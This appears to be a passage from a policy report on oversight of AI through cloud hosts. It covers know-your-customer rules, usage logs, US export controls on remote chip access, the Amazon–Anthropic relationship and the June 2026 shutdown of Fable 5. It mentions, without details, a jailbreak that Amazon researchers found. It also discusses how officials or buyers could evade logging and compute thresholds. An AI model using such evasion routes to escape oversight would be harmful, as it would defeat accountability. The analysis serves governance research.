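The host would also have to decide how long to keep the other details, such as the account, the time and the number of tokens. These take up little space and reveal less than the text, but they still show who used the model and how often, so they need a time limit too, and a year might be reasonable. A court that learned of a plot within the first 30 days could order the host to preserve the text. If it learned three months later, it could establish that the minister's account had sent 400 requests in the week before parliament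 was suspended, but not what the requests contained, unless someone had kept a copy.

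## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

If a law required every host to keep usage logs, none would risk losing customers to a less strict rival. Banks already follow similar rules, known as know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify each customer's identity before serving them and to keep a record of it. Since 2021, the US government has been trying to extend parts of this system to cloud computing.

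### Why banks comply

When someone opens an account at an American bank, the bank has to collect their name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also has to identify one person who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes. While the account is open, the bank watches for unusual payments and reports suspicious ones to the Treasury Department without telling the customer.

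Neglecting these duties can be expensive. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. It agreed to pay about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the size of its American retail business. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume out of its automatic monitoring for more than six years. TD had files on its customers but did not adequately monitor how they used their accounts.

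A bank loses little business by asking for a passport, because its competitors have the same duty and will ask for one too. Most countries follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, so a customer who tries a bank abroad will usually face similar questions.

Bank supervisors can send examiners to read a bank's files and test whether its monitoring works. They also benefit from how payments are recorded. If a bank sent $10,000 to another bank without recording it, the sender's accounts would not balance, and the receiving bank would still have a record of the payment. A request to an AI model leaves no matching record at a second company unless the host and the developer each keep one.

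Under international standards, banks should take extra care with foreign heads of state, ministers and other senior officials, for example by establishing where their wealth came from and monitoring their accounts more closely. But the American identification rule exempts government agencies, so a bank does not have to run the standard identity check when a federal department opens an account.

### The 2021 order and the 2023 proposal

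On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to launch attacks, then moving on before investigators could trace them.

The order covered services that let customers run software of their own choice. This includes rented compute, but probably not managed model services such as Bedrock.

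AI gave know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing a second purpose. In October 2022, the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced chips. They proposed a KYC scheme for customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model.

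Egan and Heim's proposed threshold would count the total arithmetic operations a customer ran. Hosts already bill for each chip by the hour and can convert those hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Hosts would have to gather information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. Egan and Heim also wanted hosts to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, partly to prevent a runaway AI system from renting machines.

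They opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds. The United States loses control of a chip once it is shipped to China, but a host can cut off a rented chip at any moment and can see how much each customer uses. A ban would also push Chinese companies towards their own hardware or hosts elsewhere. Their paper covered only the development of models, not the use of finished ones.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

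Commerce published its proposed rule in January 2024, three years after the order. American hosts would have had to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. They would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and keep the record for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks.

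The proposal would also have required hosts to report, within 15 days, a foreign customer who was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This duty came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", barring or restricting accounts held by a particular foreign person or by customers in a particular country. Hosts with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

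Cloud companies and trade groups objected to the cost and the amount of personal information involved. A host cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule aimed at foreigners would have affected Americans too. Critics also argued that honest foreign customers would move to hosts outside the US, and that a hacker with a stolen identity and payment card would pass the checks.

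Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for requiring reports on training. The 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirements.

### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues used these American plans as a case study for the four roles they proposed for hosts. As a securer, the host protects its data centres and the AI models inside them from threats such as a foreign spy agency stealing a developer's work. As a record keeper, it links computing use to real organisations, which helps investigators find out who was responsible after an incident. As a verifier, it confirms a customer's identity and checks the customer's reports to the government about a training run against the computing power used. As an enforcer, it can refuse to run a model that lacks a required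 licence or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues had in mind high-level records, such as how much computing power a customer had used, which are much less detailed than a log of prompts and answers. They also recommended extending identity checks to domestic customers who use computing power at frontier scale, since the 2021 order and the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers.

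### Shenzhen University's AWS account

Without know-your-customer checks, Chinese organisations can get access to restricted chips through the cloud. Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services, based on more than 50 procurement documents that Chinese institutions had published over the previous year. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, neither of which Nvidia could sell to China.

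This was apparently legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable American laws.

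AWS may not have known that the university was the user, because the university got access through an intermediary. A check on the account holder alone would have found a Chinese technology company with a valid means of payment. AWS would have needed to ask the intermediary who its customers were, as the 2024 proposal would have required of foreign resellers. The information came from a tender document that the university itself had published, which a buyer trying to hide its use would not have done.

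Reuters also found that Sichuan University had bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, again through a Chinese supplier. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered that purchase, because it was for the use of a finished model.

### The rule on chips in data centres

In January 2026, the US began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chip sales to China case by case. One condition, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), is that the Chinese buyer must run "rigorous" KYC checks on its customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, to keep out military users and companies on American blacklists. This makes the company closest to the user responsible for the checks, but American officials will have trouble inspecting a data centre in China.

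A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns data centres in other countries that rent chips to Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop customers from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

The rule controls the chips rather than declaring cloud access to be an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of those places.

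Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and the government can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre that starts with permitted customers needs a licence to switch to Chinese ones later. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a strong threat to any host that needs to buy more chips.

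The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Sites count together if they are networked to work as one.

To comply, a host must know where each customer is headquartered, who ultimately owns it, and how much computing power the host provides to all its Chinese-owned customers combined. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. Export regulations generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years. These duties do not require a host to record what a customer asked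 a model.

The rule might still cover some use of finished models, since it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if the rule covered only training.

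Shenzhen University's purchase would have been far too small to trigger the rule by itself. At AWS's list price at the time, about $98 an hour, $28,000 would have rented one machine with eight H100s for around 12 days. Eight H100s are about 1% of the threshold, so they would matter only if the same data centre had many other Chinese customers. A university also may not count as a "company".

A larger buyer could stay below the limit by spreading its work across several hosts. If it rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated hosts with no other Chinese customers, it would have 3,500 chips and none of the hosts would need a licence. Egan and Heim foresaw this and wanted hosts to share customer information, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law. Training one large model across five companies would be awkward, but the work of answering requests to a finished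 model is easy to divide.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, so Amazon and Microsoft can keep supplying their data centres in Singapore more easily than local competitors can. The rule also removes an unenforced control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although the government has other ways to restrict a model, such as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

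### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote access to chips directly, as it controls shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The November rule has made the bill less urgent, but the bill would probably still close a gap. Because the rule works through exports, it appears to leave out chips that never left the US, so a Chinese company could still rent them from an American data centre. The bill would also give Commerce firmer legal ground, since BIS had said for years that cloud access was outside its export rules. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about past data centre deals "contestable".

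Two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains. One of the sponsors said it would give companies "legal clarity". Currently, a host that reads something alarming in a stored prompt may have to ask its lawyers whether it can tell anyone. Banks have long had this clarity, because American law requires them to report suspicious payments and protects them from customer lawsuits over those reports.

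### A customer file compared with a usage log

The table compares what an investigator could learn from each kind of record. The first column applies if a host keeps the file described in the 2024 proposal, along with its normal billing data.

| Question | KYC file | Usage log |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account? | Name and address, checked by the host | Often just an account number |
| Who owns or controls that organisation? | Yes, if the host investigates ownership | No |
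| Who paid? | Yes | No |
| How much did the customer use? | Total computing power or spending | The size of each request |
| Which model did they use, and when? | Perhaps, from the bill | Yes, for each request |
| What did they ask, and what came back? | No | Yes, until the host deletes the text |
| Who was typing? | No | Only if each person has their own login |
| How long does the record last? | Two years after the account closes | Up to 30 days for Fable on Bedrock and Google Cloud |

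Suppose the defence minister who wants to replace disloyal officers uses the ministry's own account. The KYC file would accurately describe the customer as a defence ministry that pays its bills and uses a moderate amount of AI. That information would be useless here, because only the log would contain the request for a plan to remove particular generals.

A more careful minister might have a friend's consultancy open the account. The log would then contain the same incriminating requests, but under the name of an obscure company. The KYC file could be decisive here, because it might identify the friend as the owner. A log is therefore much more useful to an investigator if the host has also verified its customers, and a law on logging should probably require both.

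The minister's use would also be tiny. At Microsoft's launch prices for Fable 5, 400 requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than $40. Thresholds based on computing power can identify a company training a frontier model, but they would miss almost anyone who misuses a finished one.

### How much of the bank model would carry over

Banking shows that a government can make private companies refuse customers, keep records for years and report their own clients, and that the companies can still be profitable. Under the logging conditions at Amazon and Google, customers have to take the host's word that its logs are complete. Examiners like those in banking could check the logs if they were allowed to visit the host without warning and compare the logs with its meters. Fines on the scale of TD Bank's would give the host a reason to find gaps before the examiners did.

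The precedent is much weaker for misuse by officials. The 2021 order, the 2024 proposal and the November rule all concern foreigners, and the American bank rule exempts government agencies from identification. A logging law modelled on these rules would probably leave out the American government, whose leaders would have the most to gain from unlogged access. The international standards for senior foreign officials are a better model because they treat high office as a reason for closer monitoring. A legislature could apply this principle to its own ministers, but it would have to do so before they had enough power to block it.

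Cost is a fair objection to checking everyone. Heim and colleagues kept their scheme affordable by aiming at customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, for whom a few hours of a lawyer's time is a trivial expense. For someone who spends $40 a month, even a $20 identity check would be a large added cost. Hosts could reduce the cost by relying on checks a customer's bank has already done, at least for customers who pay from an account in their own name. They could also limit full checks to the few models that can do the most harm, as Anthropic does with retention.

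Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by arguing that hosts already know how much computing power each customer uses, so a scheme based on that figure collects little new information. This argument works well for KYC files but poorly for prompt logs, which record what customers write. KYC files also carry risks. A dissident may have good reasons not to give her passport to a company that her government can pressure, and a thief who steals the files gets every customer's name and payment details.

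The effect on business depends on whether customers can switch to hosts with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would need support from other countries to keep AI work from moving to such places. They also warn that stricter oversight could make American hosts less attractive to foreign governments. For now, the US can influence many foreign hosts through the chips they buy, as it does with the November rule. Closed frontier models could give it similar influence, since a foreign host can't offer Claude unless Anthropic agrees to supply it. If American law required logs wherever an American company's model ran, a customer who moved to a host abroad would still face the same condition.

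## Amazon and Anthropic: what a host can do to a developer

A cloud host could demand better usage logs from a developer without waiting for a law. It supplies the machines that run the developer's models, and it could threaten to stop supplying them unless the developer kept a log that outsiders could check. Amazon and Anthropic are the best-documented host and developer, because Anthropic had to describe their relationship in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

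Amazon operates Bedrock, so it can record what Bedrock customers ask Claude without threatening Anthropic. On the machines Amazon rents to Anthropic, only Anthropic can log what its staff ask a model, so Amazon would have to threaten to withhold cloud access to get those requests logged.

### Shareholder, landlord and sales channel

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) values the stake at about $161 billion, based on the price of $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November. Amazon had invested about $18 billion.

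These shares carry no votes, so Amazon can't use them to order Anthropic to keep logs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the directors.

Amazon also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with it between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Amazon helps to sell Claude too. Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounts brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. The hosts keep a fee on these sales.

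Amazon also finances Anthropic, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Each step becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. Amazon could have made logging a condition of this money too, but Zinner mentions no such term.

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Amazon sells its own Nova models, which compete with Claude. A record of what Anthropic's researchers ask their unreleased models would be very useful to a rival, so Anthropic would have a good reason to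 refuse Amazon a log that Amazon could read. A log that showed outsiders only salted hashes would be easier for Anthropic to accept.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

How much Amazon could demand depends on which other hosts Anthropic can use. The table combines the commitments that Lichtenberg and Zinner took from versions of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
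|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a similar breach by Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a similar breach by Microsoft, though it can cancel capacity that never arrives |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

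SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, can also leave on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) put the cost of the original deal at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has since signed further deals, and Zinner puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. The minimum payments to Amazon and Google average about $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion a month over their terms, so SpaceXAI may soon receive more than both minimums combined.

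It is less clear when Amazon may stop serving Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 documents that Anthropic filed with the prospectus. They include Amazon's financing agreement but apparently no contract for computing, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. Cloud contracts usually let a host suspend a customer that breaks the law or endangers other customers, but one as large as Anthropic has probably negotiated its own terms.

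Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one host. It has begun to lease data centres of its own. It also spent years building software that moves work between different chips and clouds, and it manages its capacity as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. In an emergency, this software is useful only if another host has spare capacity, and Anthropic describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive".

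### How Fable 5 went offline in June

The clearest evidence of what Amazon can do to Anthropic comes from three weeks in June 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5 soon after its release on 9 June. Amazon told Anthropic about it.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

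On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

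The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users and asked AWS to revoke access in all Regions. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly five hours after the letter arrived.

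Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted until the Commerce Department withdrew the original order on 30 June.

### Arguments over the shutdown

Anthropic called the problem a "narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that people could achieve the same thing with other models. It said new models would essentially stop coming out if the government applied this standard to every developer. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research, and that the model had been helping with the kind of defensive work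 it was meant for.

The administration's side blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. An official added that other developers' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

These accounts are partly compatible. A jailbreak that works on many models may do more damage on the most capable one, so Anthropic could be right that the method was ordinary and the government could still be right to worry about this model. The greater risk would justify fixing the safeguards quickly, but it is a weaker argument for a ban that stopped friendly governments' security teams, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, from using the model.

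Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Jassy's call may therefore have affected the timing of the order more than the decision to issue one.

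The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular dealings. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Just Security found no precedent for a letter covering foreign nationals everywhere.

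Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets Commerce impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, the law firm, saw problems with both grounds. Commerce appeared to be treating an AI model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code, for the first time. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, contrary to its earlier advice on cloud access. The letter applied to foreigners from any country, although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. The firm accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying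 about foreign intelligence services.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Courts often dismiss such cases once the government withdraws the order, so the next developer to receive a similar letter may face the same uncertainty. It would have to obey within hours or risk prosecution while it argued about the law.

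### What the episode means for logging

The shutdown shows that a company can quickly cut off customers who reach a model through its servers. Someone who had downloaded the model could have kept using it. In principle, a developer or host could cut off unlogged use just as fast.

Amazon got this result through the government. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it threatened to withhold machines from Anthropic or relied on a term in their contract. It isn't clear that Jassy wanted an export ban. Amazon said in its statement only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Amazon alone could force Anthropic to act. Anthropic resisted hours of requests from officials and complied only when it received an order that carried penalties.

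Similarly, if Amazon learned that Anthropic was letting someone use a powerful model without logging that use, Amazon could tell a regulator with the power to order Anthropic to stop. This might work well against a rogue executive at a developer.

Having the host report misuse to the government would work badly if the misuser were a senior official, because the host would be reporting the official to the official's own government. The government could also use its power to issue export orders to get around logging. If a defence minister wanted an account that leaves no record and the developer refused, the minister's colleagues could threaten the developer's most profitable model with an export order. The developer would then have to weigh one secret exemption against the loss of all its customers. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. Such an exemption would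 be harder to extract if the developer, the host and outside witnesses all had to take part in it.

Missing identity data also made the shutdown much broader than the order required. Know-your-customer checks would have helped only if they covered individual users. A check on a Californian software company would identify it as American, but the order depended on the nationality of each employee typing prompts. Anthropic would have needed a separate login for each of those employees, linked to a passport check. It might then have kept Fable running for Americans.

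More precise records could also make such orders more common. The June order shut out paying customers in the United States and caused an outcry in the industry. An order that quietly cut off 500 named foreigners would attract less opposition, even if some of them were journalists or political exiles.

### What withholding capacity would cost

Suppose Amazon, acting alone, told Anthropic to log its internal use or lose its AWS machines for three months. A rough calculation shows why the threat would be awkward.

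Amazon would lose rent if it stopped delivering capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments average $0.9 billion a month, or about $2.8 billion over three months. Anthropic owes the minimum however much capacity it uses, but it pays only as Amazon delivers that capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon could recover some of the loss by renting the machines to somebody else.

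Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth far more than three months' rent. If the dispute reduced Anthropic's share price by 5%, those shares would lose about $8 billion in value. Amazon would also lose its fees on any Claude sales that moved to Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic would lose the use of the AWS machines. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If its spending on AWS brought in revenue at that average rate and it could not move the work elsewhere, it would lose about $5.7 billion in revenue over three months. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A move away from Amazon might cost a similar amount.

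| Three months without AWS machines | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Loses $2.8 billion | Saves $2.8 billion |
| Revenue from Claude | Loses some sales fees | Loses up to $5.7 billion |
| Emergency move | None | $3–5 billion |
| A 5% fall in Anthropic's shares | Loses $8 billion on paper | No direct cost, but its other shareholders lose about $67 billion |

Anthropic would probably not bear both the full loss of revenue and the full cost of moving, since moving the work would protect the revenue. It could also shift machines from research to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spends far more on computing for future models than on answering customers. But its customers can usually reduce their use or leave at short notice, so those who faced delays might go to OpenAI and not return.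 Postponing research could also let a competitor get ahead.

Anthropic could survive the expense, though finding enough replacement chips would be harder than paying for them. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). In November it raised about $105 billion more, roughly $79 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private share sale that Lichtenberg describes.

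Amazon would also run a legal risk. If the contract didn't allow it to demand logs, withholding the machines could count as a serious breach. If Amazon then failed to restore them, Anthropic could end the agreement and escape most of the $110 billion it had promised to spend over ten years.

In the earlier example of a host weighing up a logging rule, the expected saving from the log was $50 million a year, which is tiny compared with the billions Amazon would be risking.

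Keeping the log would cost Anthropic very little, at least in storage. Anthropic would probably comply if it believed Amazon's threat, provided Amazon could not read its research. But both companies can work this out, and Anthropic would have good reason to think Amazon was bluffing.

### When Anthropic would believe the threat

A smaller threat from Amazon would be more convincing. For example, Amazon could refuse to offer Anthropic's next model on Bedrock until the two companies had agreed on logging. Suppose Bedrock brings in half of Anthropic's sales through cloud providers, or 22% of its total revenue. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so those sales would be worth about $1.2 billion a month. If a tenth of them depended on having the new model, each month's delay would put $120 million at risk. Amazon could also drop this demand without having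 ruined the relationship.

But the delay would hurt Amazon too, because Google and Microsoft could sell the model from the first day, and some of Amazon's customers would switch to them. Anthropic could also withhold a model from Bedrock if it disliked Amazon's terms. It already has considerable influence over Bedrock, since Amazon enforces Anthropic's retention condition for Fable.

Amazon's bargaining position is strongest before it signs a new contract. Anthropic told investors that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities" of computing power, so it will probably want more than it has already ordered. Amazon could offer the extra machines on condition that Anthropic logs all use of its models on them and lets an outside auditor check the log. Amazon would not break any promise by declining to sell more, and if Anthropic agreed to the clause in advance, Amazon could lawfully enforce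 it later. Anthropic has accepted conditions on money from its suppliers before. Zinner notes that part of Google's promised financing depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets.

SpaceXAI will be able to make a more believable threat than Amazon once the initial periods end in early 2027, because it can then end the contract on 90 days' notice without breaching it. At full capacity, Anthropic would have to replace machines it rents for $3.1 billion a month, and SpaceXAI would lose that rent unless it found another tenant. But none of the published accounts of the prospectus describes SpaceXAI as a shareholder in Anthropic, so it may have no stake to protect. Its Grok models also compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic might suspect that SpaceXAI wanted logs more to learn its secrets than to prevent abuse. Anthropic could use the same 90-day clause to leave.

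A legal duty would change these calculations for any host. If Amazon faced a large fine for renting machines to a developer that kept no logs, it would lose money by giving in to Anthropic, and Anthropic would know that. A scandal could have a similar effect. If investigators found that an Anthropic executive had used an unlogged model to interfere in an election, Amazon might decide that doing nothing would damage its reputation and its stake in Anthropic more than a dispute would.

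Even if Anthropic accepted a logging clause, the clause would apply only to Amazon's machines. Anthropic built its software to move work between suppliers, so an executive who wanted to avoid the log could have a request run at Google or SpaceXAI. To close that gap, Amazon would have to require logs wherever Anthropic ran its models. That would be much harder to negotiate, because Amazon would be setting terms for its competitors' machines.

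## Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Israel: refusing a state customer

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Google and Amazon supply the same government under a contract called Project Nimbus, which reportedly forbids them from cutting off services in this way. Both cases mainly concern storage and general AI services rather than frontier models. But a logging condition can restrain officials only if the cloud provider is free to refuse a government, and Microsoft apparently had more freedom to do so than Google and Amazon have.

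### What journalists reported about Unit 8200

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken the company's terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects.

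The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and another said officers searched them for excuses to arrest people. Several sources insisted the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

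Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft to store or process data. A few weeks later, Microsoft found information in its own records that is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

### An investigation that opened no customer files

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations. The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the ministry's content. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result to employees on 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure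 storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Microsoft had grounds to act because the ministry had bought these services on standard terms. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the company's Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Neither Smith's message nor the summary states outright that the ministry broke the terms. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, and does not report restoring the services.

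Business records were useful here because storing thousands of terabytes abroad produces large bills. They would be much less useful against the defence minister in the earlier examples, whose 400 requests to a frontier model would cost less than $40.

Even when a customer's bills were large, Microsoft needed to know where to look. Its first review had also relied on internal documents and staff interviews, and found nothing. The second began with what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations" from the Guardian. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A host that promises not to look at its customers' data may have to learn about misuse from a journalist or a whistleblower.

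Microsoft's final report, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) covered in early June, describes five changes. Microsoft is improving its checks before signing contracts related to national security, and will periodically review how its policies apply as circumstances change. It is giving employees more guidance on acceptable use and has added a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. These steps should make it easier for a worried engineer to reach someone with authority, but none of them gives Microsoft a new way to see what a government does with its services.

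### What the ministry lost and what it kept

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but did not say how many or name the unit. The ministry kept software, professional services, help with cybersecurity, and other Azure and AI services such as language translation.

The military could perhaps have resumed the work under another account. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, said that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

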